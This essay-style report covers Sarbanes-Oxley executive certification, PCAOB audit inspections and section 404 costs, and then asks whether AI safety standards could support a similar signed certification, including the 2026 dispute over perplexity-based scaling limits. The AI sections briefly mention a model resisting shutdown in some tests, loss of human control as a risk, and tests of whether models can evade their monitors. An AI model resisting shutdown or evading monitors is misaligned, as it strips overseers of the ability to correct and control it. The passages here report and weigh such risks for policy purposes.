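States still license CPAs, but an auditor can now lose the right to audit public companies without losing a license. By law, public companies and brokerage firms fund the PCAOB through fees, so accounting firms can't cut off its money. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, about 70 times the Public Oversight Board's budget cap.

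Some of the old secrecy remains. The Act keeps most of the inspection process confidential, including firms' objections to draft reports. The public sees the final findings on individual audits, but not those the PCAOB dropped before the final report.

### What inspectors have found

The usual measure of an audit firm's performance is its deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the rates for the six largest firms.

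| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB notes in its report on Deloitte. If an auditor skips a stock count, for example, the recorded goods are usually in the warehouse anyway. The rates in the table imply that 39 of 312 audits in 2025 were deficient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) lists one restatement among 312 inspected audits, apparently the same ones. The Center is not neutral, and some errors may take years to surface, but the figures suggest that most of the companies with deficient audits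 had sound accounts.

The rates are also a poor measure of audits in general, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects for their apparent risk and only some at random. They also can't show whether auditors do better work than before 2002, because peer reviewers published nothing comparable.

Even under the PCAOB, the largest firms have not improved steadily. The combined rate for the Big Four, the first four firms in the table, was 12 percent in 2020 and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, according to *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025). It then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Smaller firms and other kinds of audit look much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they chose in 2025, according to *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg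 Tax, 2026).

### Did the auditors improve, or did the inspectors relax?

The fall in 2025 came while the PCAOB was under political attack. That year the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chairman, a retired EY auditor, took office in February 2026. The PCAOB cut its budget by about 9 percent and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817.

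The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether audits could have improved so fast. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four rate would have been 14 to 17 percent, not 8. The blog puts the odds that chance explains the combined fall at about 1 in 14,000, but that calculation can't distinguish better audits from gentler inspectors or an easier selection of audits.

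The blog also notes that the four reports were dated between May 21 and July 22, 2026, with EY's last, whereas the previous year's had all carried the same February date. The author suspects that firms persuaded the board to remove some findings, but admits that this is speculation.

At least some of the improvement is probably real. The rates had already fallen in 2024, after firms increased training and supervision, and EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In September 2025, months before the new members arrived, the PCAOB's acting chair reported lower preliminary rates for that year. But regulators in 52 jurisdictions reported more problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. That survey covers the same six global networks, though their firms in other countries do separate audits under different regulators.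 Congress could settle the question by asking for the draft reports. A company's audit committee can ask its auditor what changed between the draft and final reports.

Discipline has weakened more clearly. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It finished most of those cases before its previous chair was forced out that July. The new board still pursues enforcement, and in November 2026 it created five specialist investigation units, according to Prickett's *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (2026).

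A standard the PCAOB adopted in 2024 would have required the largest audit firms to bring in an outside expert to help evaluate their quality control systems. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping that requirement, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

Investors have few other ways to compare firms. The panel of 2000 wanted peer review reports to include measures of audit quality, but the AICPA said it could not find any that were relevant, objective and measurable. In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted rules that would have made firms publish figures such as staff workloads and turnover. It withdrew them less than three months later, according to a board member's statement in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*.

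## What was still unwritten when executives began to certify in 2002?

By the summer of 2002, an executive certifying a company's accounts could rely on more than 140 FASB standards, half a century of auditing standards and a settled legal test of what was material. There was much less guidance for certifying the company's controls. The COSO framework was ten years old, but few companies outside banking had assessed their controls against it. The SEC had never told managers how to use it, and auditors used their standard for reporting on controls mainly at banks. The SEC and the PCAOB supplied most of what was missing over the next five years, while executives were already certifying.

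### From the first oath to the first guidance

The SEC proposed its own certificate on June 14, 2002, before Congress required one. WorldCom revealed its false accounts eleven days later. On June 27 the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies with more than $1.2 billion in revenue to either swear that their recent reports were materially accurate or explain under oath why they could not. The SEC estimated that each sworn statement would take about 25 hours to prepare.

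The list named 947 companies, according to the SEC (2002). About 250 of them had unusual financial years and could file later, but the rest had to file by August 14. On that day a corporate lawyer told CNN (2002) that there was "a lot of confusion."

The order did not depend on any new standard. The officers were swearing to the accuracy of reports they had already published, and there were long-established ways to judge that accuracy under GAAP and court rulings.

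Section 906 took effect on July 30, the day the Act became law, so executives had to attach a certificate backed by criminal penalties to their next report. They had no instructions for filing it. According to the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003), companies used at least five methods. Some sent the certificate to the SEC as private correspondence, and others printed it in the report. The SEC standardized the filing a year later.

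The section 302 certificate, which took effect on August 29, 2002, had a bigger gap. The SEC had defined one of its terms, "disclosure controls and procedures," which was new, but left the other, "internal controls," to the auditing literature. FindLaw's *Securities and Exchange Commission Requires Internal Control Report for Annual Reports* describes continuing uncertainty about what managers were responsible for. In June 2003, the SEC replaced "internal controls" with "internal control over financial reporting," which it defined.

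| Date | What happened | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2002 | The SEC orders sworn statements from 947 large companies | Nothing basic, since the statements concerned published reports |
| July 30, 2002 | The criminal certificate under section 906 takes effect | Instructions for filing it |
| August 29, 2002 | The section 302 certificate takes effect | A definition of "internal controls" and a method for evaluating controls |
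| June 5, 2003 | The SEC adopts its rule on annual controls reports | A method for managers, and a new standard for auditors |
| June 17, 2004 | The SEC approves the PCAOB's first standard for auditing controls | A method for managers |
| May 23–24, 2007 | The SEC adopts guidance for managers, and the PCAOB replaces its standard | Experience at smaller companies, which had not begun to report |

The SEC treated the controls half of the certificate as unfinished. When it revised the wording in 2003, it let officers leave out some references to internal control over financial reporting until their company's first annual controls report was due. For companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares, the first reports were due for financial years ending on or after June 15, 2004. The SEC later moved that date to November 15, so most large companies first reported in early 2005, more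 than two years after their executives began certifying controls.

### The tests of a suitable framework

In October 2002 the SEC proposed to let managers write their reports on internal controls more or less as they liked. All 17 commenters who addressed the contents of the report wanted more criteria or standards. Several argued that investors could not compare companies' reports unless managers had judged their controls in the same way.

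The 2003 rule therefore required a suitable framework. Four of its five tests came from the auditors' own standards for attestation, and commenters had suggested the fifth:

1. The framework must be free from bias. One that a company wrote for itself would be hard to defend.
2. It must permit reasonably consistent measurements of a company's controls, both qualitative and quantitative. Two competent people who examine the same controls should reach similar conclusions.
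3. It must be complete enough to include every factor that would change the conclusion. A framework that covered invoices and ignored the honesty of senior managers would fail.
4. It must be relevant to internal control over financial reporting.
5. A body that follows due process must have established it, after distributing it widely for public comment.

The SEC declared that COSO's framework met these tests but did not explain how it met each one. COSO passed the last test easily, because its sponsors had published a draft and consulted more than a thousand people. The sponsors included both auditors and the financial executives whose work they examine, which made it harder for either group to bias the framework. The framework covered financial reporting explicitly. The SEC filled one gap in its coverage by writing COSO's 1994 addendum on the theft of assets into the legal definition of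 internal control. It also helped that auditors had adopted COSO's own definition in 1995 and that banks already used it.

Consistent measurement was the weakest point, since the framework produces no score and leaves each component to judgment. The rule that a single material weakness prevents a verdict of "effective" partly made up for this, although two managers might still disagree about whether a fault was material.

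The SEC let managers use frameworks other than COSO. It named Canadian and British frameworks as suitable choices and allowed for new ones. Managers who used a foreign framework in an SEC report had to state whether controls were effective, even though some of those frameworks did not require it.

The COSO framework sets out the components of good control but, as the SEC acknowledged in December 2006, no approach for managers to follow in evaluating their own controls. At the pump maker described earlier, managers using the framework would want a check on December's sales, but the framework doesn't specify how many invoices to retest, which warehouses to visit or how much paperwork to keep. Several commenters asked for such guidance in 2003, and the SEC refused, saying that methods should vary from company to company.

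### How the auditors' standard filled the gap

The PCAOB adopted Auditing Standard No. 2 in March 2004. When the SEC approved the standard, PCAOB chairman William McDonough said that auditors had previously "merely considered" internal controls and would now have to test them in detail (PCAOB, 2004). The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) explains that the auditor had to give one opinion on whether management's assessment was fairly stated and another on whether the controls were effective. To give the first opinion, the auditor also had to examine how management had made its assessment.

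The SEC received 31 comment letters. Companies generally opposed the standard and accounting firms supported it, but most writers on both sides wanted more guidance. The SEC approved it anyway on June 17, 2004, five months before the end of the first financial years it would cover.

Managers had almost no instructions, although auditors now had detailed ones. Some companies developed their own methods, while others hired consultants or bought software. Many managers also followed the auditors' standard, because the auditor would judge their evaluation by it. At a public meeting in April 2005, the SEC heard that managers were paying more attention to controls. It also heard that many of the problems came from the PCAOB's standard itself and from overly cautious readings of that standard and the SEC's rules.

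That May, the SEC and its staff responded with general statements about judgment and reasonable assurance. An advisory committee reported in 2006 that the process was poorly suited to small companies. Such companies have too few employees to divide every job between two people, and their executives are close enough to daily work to override controls easily. Their procedures also change too often for elaborate documentation to stay accurate.

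The SEC did not adopt guidance on how to evaluate internal controls until May 23, 2007. Mondaq's *SEC and PCAOB Reform and Harmonize SOX 404 Requirements* describes it as the first such guidance for managers. The SEC told managers to start with the risks of a material misstatement and concentrate on the controls that addressed those risks. In announcing the guidance, the SEC (2007) said the section 404 process was never meant to become "inflexible, burdensome, and wasteful."

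The PCAOB adopted Auditing Standard No. 5 the next day, and the SEC approved it in July. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), auditors would no longer give an opinion on management's assessment, so they no longer needed to audit management's method. They could use what they had learned in earlier years and rely more on work by others, such as the company's internal auditors. At a company with many sites, they could choose which sites to test based on risk instead of covering a large share of the business.

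The meaning of "material weakness" also changed twice while executives were signing certificates that used the term:

| Period | Controls had a material weakness if |
|---|---|
| Until 2004 | they did not reduce the risk of an undetected material misstatement to "a relatively low level" |
| 2004 to 2007 | there was "more than a remote likelihood" that they would miss one |
| From 2007 | there was a "reasonable possibility" that they would miss one |

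The second change, made in 2007, left the threshold formally the same. The PCAOB had borrowed "remote" from the accounting rule on lawsuits and other possible losses. Under that rule, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Conforming Amendments* (2004) explains, anything more than remote is either reasonably possible or probable. The PCAOB changed the wording because some auditors and companies had been treating errors much less likely than that as "more than remote."

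### What companies disclosed before and after section 404

If a signature alone were enough to expose problems, companies should have disclosed most of their weak controls soon after August 2002. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) found 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness in SEC filings from August 2002 to November 2004. These companies tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others, and many had put too little money or staff into accounting.

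Section 404 then began to apply to the larger companies. Cunningham reports that auditors had issued 480 adverse opinions on controls by 2005. That is nearly twice the 261 companies that had disclosed weaknesses over the previous two-plus years, even though companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares did not yet have to report. Some of the 261 had probably found their weaknesses while preparing for section 404, so the contrast may understate the change.

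But the jump from 261 to 480 can't show how much the missing standards had mattered, because several things changed at once. Under section 302, officers had to report material weaknesses to the auditors and the audit committee, but the certificate did not clearly require them to tell the public about a weakness unless they had made significant changes to the controls. Under section 404, they had to publish it. They also had to test their controls against a framework and keep evidence, and more faults may have counted as material weaknesses under the new definition. At most companies, auditors were also testing the controls themselves for the first time.

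Smaller companies offer a rough way to separate out the auditor's part. Their managers began publishing controls reports for financial years ending on or after December 15, 2007, and Congress exempted them from the auditor's attestation before it applied to them. In Cunningham's figures, 27.4 percent of the companies without an attestation called their controls ineffective in 2007. Their executives had been signing section 302 certificates for five years. Having to use published criteria and give a yes-or-no answer seems to have drawn out many admissions even when no auditor tested the controls. But small companies tend to have weaker controls, and without a matching count for the earlier years it is hard to say how many of these admissions were new.

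Many companies with weak controls still did not report the weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported a control weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that share fell over the study period. Larger companies, companies that needed to raise money and clients of the biggest audit firms were less likely to have reported one.

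A later study by Rice, Weber and Wu, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), suggests a reason. It found that after a restatement, companies that had admitted weak controls were more likely than those that had not to be sued by shareholders and to replace their managers or auditor. Admitting weaknesses gave plaintiffs evidence that managers had known about them, so managers who understood this had a reason not to look hard for weaknesses.

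Like the Center for Audit Quality's figures on restatements, both studies leave out companies that fixed a weakness in time. Cunningham cites another study, which followed 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006. Within a year, 59 percent had fixed the problem, but 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness three years later. He takes this as a sign that the reports did not work well, although 59 percent within a year is a fairly respectable result.

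### What investors made of the signatures

The sworn statements of August 2002 gave researchers an unusually clear test because hundreds of companies had the same deadline. If investors learned something from a signature, the company's share price should have moved more than the wider market would explain. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared companies whose officers certified by August 14 with those whose officers did not, and found no detectable reaction in either group.

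Investors may already have known which companies were in trouble, or they may have thought the oath added little to the liability officers already faced. The oath may also have made accounts more reliable without moving share prices on the day of signing. Investors knew from late June that the statements were coming and could expect nearly all officers to sign, so prices could have adjusted then.

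In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2006) found otherwise for the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order. Those that certified early gained roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percent relative to the market on the day. She argued that outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so they learn more from an oath. Her explanation is plausible, but the effect and the sample are both small.

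Investors did respond when companies disclosed control weaknesses. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Information Uncertainty* (Beneish, Billings and Hodder, 2008) compared 330 companies that disclosed weaknesses under section 302 with 383 that did so under section 404. Share prices fell by an average of 1.8 percent in the section 302 group and did not noticeably move in the section 404 group. This suggests that disclosures can be useful to investors even without an auditor's test. However, the section 404 companies were generally larger, and investors already knew more about them.

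### The trial of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was one of the companies whose officers swore to their accounts in August 2002. Richard Scrushy, its founder and chief executive, and Weston Smith, its finance chief, both certified false accounts. Staff had invented about $2.7 billion of earnings over about six years. Smith later told a court that he had balked at signing and that Scrushy had persuaded him.

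Smith went to prosecutors in March 2003 and pleaded guilty to charges that included certifying a false report. William Owens, another former finance chief, did the same a week later. That fall, Scrushy became the first chief executive to face charges under section 906. His lawyers argued that the section was too vague to be constitutional, but the trial judge let the charges stand.

At Richard Scrushy's trial, all five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs testified against him. His lawyers argued that they had run the fraud themselves, hidden it from him and then blamed him to get shorter sentences. On June 28, 2005, the jury acquitted him of all 36 remaining counts, including the false certification charges.

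Missing standards had little to do with the verdict. Hardly anyone disputed that the accounts broke GAAP, and the finance chiefs had admitted it. The main dispute was whether Scrushy knew. Section 906 requires prosecutors to prove knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt, and accounting standards are not much help with that. In 2009 an Alabama state judge, who needed only to find it more likely than not that Scrushy had known about the fraud, concluded that he had and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion in a suit brought on the company's behalf.

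Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 since. They have other laws at least as useful against an executive who knowingly publishes false accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act itself raised the maximum sentence for wire fraud to 20 years and created a securities fraud offense that carries up to 25. Adding a certification charge gives the defense another element to contest and rarely lengthens the possible sentence. The small number of section 906 cases is therefore weak evidence about whether the threat of prosecution under it deters anyone. Smith's hesitation in 2002 suggests the threat can at least make an executive stop and think.

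The SEC has an easier task, because it can sue over the section 302 certificate without proving a crime. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court confirmed that the SEC could bring a claim against an officer for certifying a false report, as well as for failing to certify.

### Who was right about the cost?

When the SEC adopted the controls rule in 2003, it estimated that the average company would spend about $91,000 a year on it, not counting the auditor's fee. The estimate was far too low. *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404*, Franklin's review of research on the section, cites a July 2004 survey of 224 companies, which expected to spend an extra $3 million on average in the first year, or $8 million for those with more than $5 billion in revenue. JetBlue's audit fees rose by 86 percent between 2003 and 2004, from $757,100 to $1,407,100. Lockheed Martin's rose from $8.3 million to $14.8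 million, although government auditors already inspected its controls every year because of its military contracts.

Some of this cost arose because companies had to start before the instructions were ready. Franklin describes internal auditors who could not tell what counted as material or how much documentation an audit would require, so they documented more when in doubt. According to figures that Cunningham cites, costs fell by 16 to 31 percent after the first year, as companies learned and one-time work ended. But the process was still expensive long after the SEC and the PCAOB had rewritten their instructions. Cunningham puts the average annual budget in recent years at about $1.6 million and 11,800 hours of work.

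The burden also falls more heavily on smaller companies. By Cunningham's figures, companies with less than $1 billion of publicly held shares spend about $1 million a year, and those with more than $10 billion spend about $2 million. Spending $1 million takes 2 percent of sales at a company with $50 million of revenue, while spending $2 million takes 0.01 percent at one with $20 billion.

Cunningham presented these figures at a hearing of a House subcommittee on June 25, 2025. He argued that fewer companies should need an auditor's attestation under section 404(b). In his view, auditors spend hours documenting controls when they could be working on difficult accounting judgments, and companies design controls to be easy to audit. He would put more weight on the officers' certificates, citing research that found better reporting under section 302 but not section 404. He supported a draft bill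 to exempt more low-revenue companies, such as biotechnology firms with no product to sell yet. A second bill would have made it easier for a company going public to keep its existing auditor.

Some of his evidence is weaker than the rest. He notes that the number of public companies has fallen from about 6,500 to 4,000 since the Act, but the decline began in the late 1990s, and he accepts that mergers and private lending contributed to it. He also cites an estimate that the median public company spends 4.3 percent of its market value on compliance. That would be $43 million for a company worth $1 billion. This is many times his own figures for section 404, so the estimate must cover much more than controls reports.

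Investors disagreed about the attestation when the SEC asked for comments on an earlier exemption. Some said it hardly affected how they valued a company, while others called it an important protection that increased their confidence in the accounts. Cunningham suggests that they disagreed because they invest differently. Someone who studies a few companies closely can judge their accounts directly, while an index fund holding thousands of companies relies on the system to keep those accounts honest. Deloitte and EY also defended the attestation, saying it finds weaknesses an ordinary audit can miss, but audit firms earn fees from it.

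Franklin cautiously favored the law in his review. He concluded that financial reporting had improved over the first decade and that fees had leveled off at companies with sound controls. The improvement is hard to credit to section 404 alone, because the Act also changed the oversight of auditors at about the same time.

Iliev (2010) avoided this problem in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying, so he compared otherwise similar companies just below and just above that line. Those that had to comply reported more cautious earnings and relied less on the estimates that managers can most easily manipulate. But compliance also reduced small companies' market value on balance. Investors apparently thought that, for companies of that size in those years, better accounts were not worth the cost. His study covers the expensive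 early period before the 2007 changes and provides little evidence about large companies, for which the cost is trivial.

Exempting small companies also has costs. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that those that failed to find or fix weak controls lost $719 million in earnings. It also estimated that share prices were slow to reflect $935 million of undisclosed bad news about controls. The $935 million is mostly a transfer from investors who bought at inflated prices to those who sold to them. The lost earnings alone would still exceed the savings, but that estimate depends on how many exempt companies had unreported weaknesses, which the researchers had to infer.

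## What written standards exist for AI safety, and how well do they measure it?

Managers reporting under section 404 could measure their controls against a framework that had been public for more than ten years. In December 2026, a frontier developer can choose among several documents written by standards bodies, governments and the developers themselves. Most describe how a company should manage risk but leave the acceptable level of risk up to the company.

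| Document | Who wrote it | Does it bind? | Does it set a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A joint committee of two international standards bodies | No | Only for management procedures |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | Outside experts chosen by the European Commission | Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are not | Each developer must set its own |
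| European harmonized standards | Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC | No, but following one creates a presumption of compliance | Late, and aimed at other uses of AI |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology | No | No |
| Safety frameworks | The developers | Mostly as the company's own promises | Yes, but the company can change it |

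### What each document requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organization that builds or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a bank with a chatbot. The organization must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organization must justify any it leaves out. A certification firm can confirm that the organization meets the standard, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate covers the management system and not the models, so in principle a company could keep it after releasing a dangerous model if it had followed its own procedures for the release decision.

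The EU code is much closer to what a safety certificate would need. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and following the code is one way to show that they have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The chapter names four risks that every signer must consider:

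- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation of people

The code requires the developer to define measurable tiers for each risk, decide which tiers would be unacceptable, and test the model with some margin for error, but it does not supply a pass mark.

Europe's harmonized AI standards are late. The European Commission requested them in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed it, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The EU had set dates for the legal duties that depend on these standards before the standards were written. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The standards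 mainly cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so even if they were ready they would not help a frontier developer much with catastrophic risk.

NIST's framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organization should tolerate. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, tests models and drafts voluntary guidance. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests. Such guidance can help two laboratories run a test in the same way, but it does not set a score that counts as safe enough.

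Developers' own safety frameworks contain thresholds. OpenAI's requires safeguards before the release of any model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. But a company that writes its own threshold can also change it. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless its safeguards were ready. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law leaves the design of these practices to the companies, on the grounds that they hold much of the expertise.

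More documents may follow. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all familiar terms from Sarbanes-Oxley. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though the White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

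### Would any of them pass the SEC's tests?

In 2003 the SEC let managers judge their controls using any framework that passed five tests. No regulator has applied those tests to AI, but they are a reasonable guide to whether a written AI safety standard could support a signed certification.

| SEC test | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU safety and security chapter | A developer's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
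| Free from bias | Largely passes, since national bodies from many countries voted on it | Largely passes, since outside experts wrote it | Fails, since the company writes its own test |
| Consistent measurement | Passes for procedures but not for risk | Weak, since developers set their own limits | Weak, since most thresholds are verbal |
| Complete | Fails, since it has no specific tests for catastrophic risks | Mostly passes, since it covers testing, security, staff responsibilities and incidents | Varies by company |
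| Relevant to the subject | Weak, since it covers AI management in general | Passes | Passes |
| Due process and public comment | Passes | Passes, with several drafts and nearly 1,000 participants | Fails |

The EU chapter comes closest, but its main weakness is that it doesn't ensure consistent measurement. Suppose two developers test the same model and find that it raises a novice's success rate on a laboratory task from 10 percent to 25 percent. One has set its limit at a doubling of the novice's success rate, and the other at a 50 percent success rate. Only the first would have to add safeguards, yet both could be following the code if each had justified its limit.

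COSO's framework was also weakest on consistent measurement, since two managers could disagree about whether a fault was serious. But both managers would be judging whether the fault could let a material misstatement into the accounts, while the two AI developers would be answering different questions.

Even with a clear threshold, a developer may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards that its framework reserved for models able to give significant help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model was that capable, but its tests could no longer rule it out. Although the precaution was sensible, it would be awkward to certify, because the signer would be vouching for a safeguard without knowing whether the model needed it.

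### Money as a unit

Accountants can compare errors because they measure nearly everything in money. If a company overstates its sales profit by $200,000 and its inventory by $300,000, an auditor can add the two and compare the $500,000 with the year's profit. An AI developer might find that a model gives dangerous answers in 2 percent of weapons tests and resists shutdown in 5 percent of another set of tests. Adding the two percentages would be meaningless, and neither indicates how much harm to expect.

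Accounts must also balance. Bookkeepers enter each transaction twice, so that what a company owns equals what it owes plus the owners' stake. Someone who invents a sale therefore has to invent something else, usually a debt owed by the customer. The books at McKesson & Robbins balanced only because they listed drugs and customer debts that didn't exist, and an auditor could have looked for the drugs. A developer that exaggerates a safety score doesn't have to make a matching false entry.

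But this contrast is easy to overstate, because measuring profit in dollars did not by itself make it comparable between companies. Under the investment credit, the same machine could add either $700 or $7,000 to a company's first-year profit. Accountants needed decades of argument and a regulator's backing before a dollar of profit meant roughly the same thing at two companies. AI developers may also be able to agree on conventions, but they have no equivalent of cash to start from, and at the end of 2026 the two leading laboratories were still arguing over what to count.

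### The argument over perplexity

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared "safety bars" existed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that the bars could be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed that developers use it to compare their models.

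A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss on a passage is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the loss with the logarithm undone. If a model gives the right token a probability of one in four every time, its loss is 2 bits and its perplexity is 2², or 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

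OpenAI published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. (Scores can be below 1 because they are on a logarithmic scale.) *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements." They would promise not to cross a limit until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools for monitoring them. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a starting date.

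Loss is attractive as a measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions, and models can't run out of room to improve on it as they have on many benchmarks. But loss per token isn't directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose one developer's model treats "accounting" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1 in 16. Another developer's model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4. Both models gave the whole word the same probability, since ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. Yet the first has a loss of 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 16, while the second has a loss of 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4.

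Developers could make their perplexity scores comparable by measuring per character instead of per token, using the same test passages, and keeping those passages out of their training data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the comparison problem but still considers the measure useful, mainly for following one developer's models over time. Even that may be difficult, because a developer can change how it splits text into tokens. OpenAI did so between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics worried that its graph did not correct for the change. OpenAI also admitted that it had used only a small amount of test text.

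Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it alone. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, which has produced much of the recent improvement.

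His best evidence came from OpenAI's own models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
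| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss roughly indicates a model's minimum capability, but it doesn't limit what later training can add.

A limit on loss could also change what developers do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concerns that laboratories would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own safety problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Companies responded similarly to the FASB's 90 percent line by writing leases that fell just below it. Pachocki had partly anticipated this by also asking for "other measurements," so Kaplan's figures are a stronger argument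 against a limit on perplexity alone than against Pachocki's whole proposal.

Kaplan would use three measures instead:

1. a capability score taken after all training is finished
2. direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
3. an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research

The first of these is imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about as wide as the gap between o1 and o3 in the table above, although the two versions of the index may not match exactly. A company whose model scored near a limit could argue that the model was on either side of it.

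Perplexity and the capability index also measure what a model can do, not whether it is safe. Only Kaplan's test of evading monitors comes close to measuring safety, and it covers one kind of danger. The proposed limits would end once developers understood their models well enough, but there is no agreed measure of that understanding.

A limit based on training computation may miss some of the models it was meant for, although computation looks easier to measure because it has a natural unit. California's law uses 10²⁶ operations as its cutoff for a frontier model, partly because operations are easy to count. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computation than that, and much less than outsiders had assumed.

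### How well tests predict behavior in use

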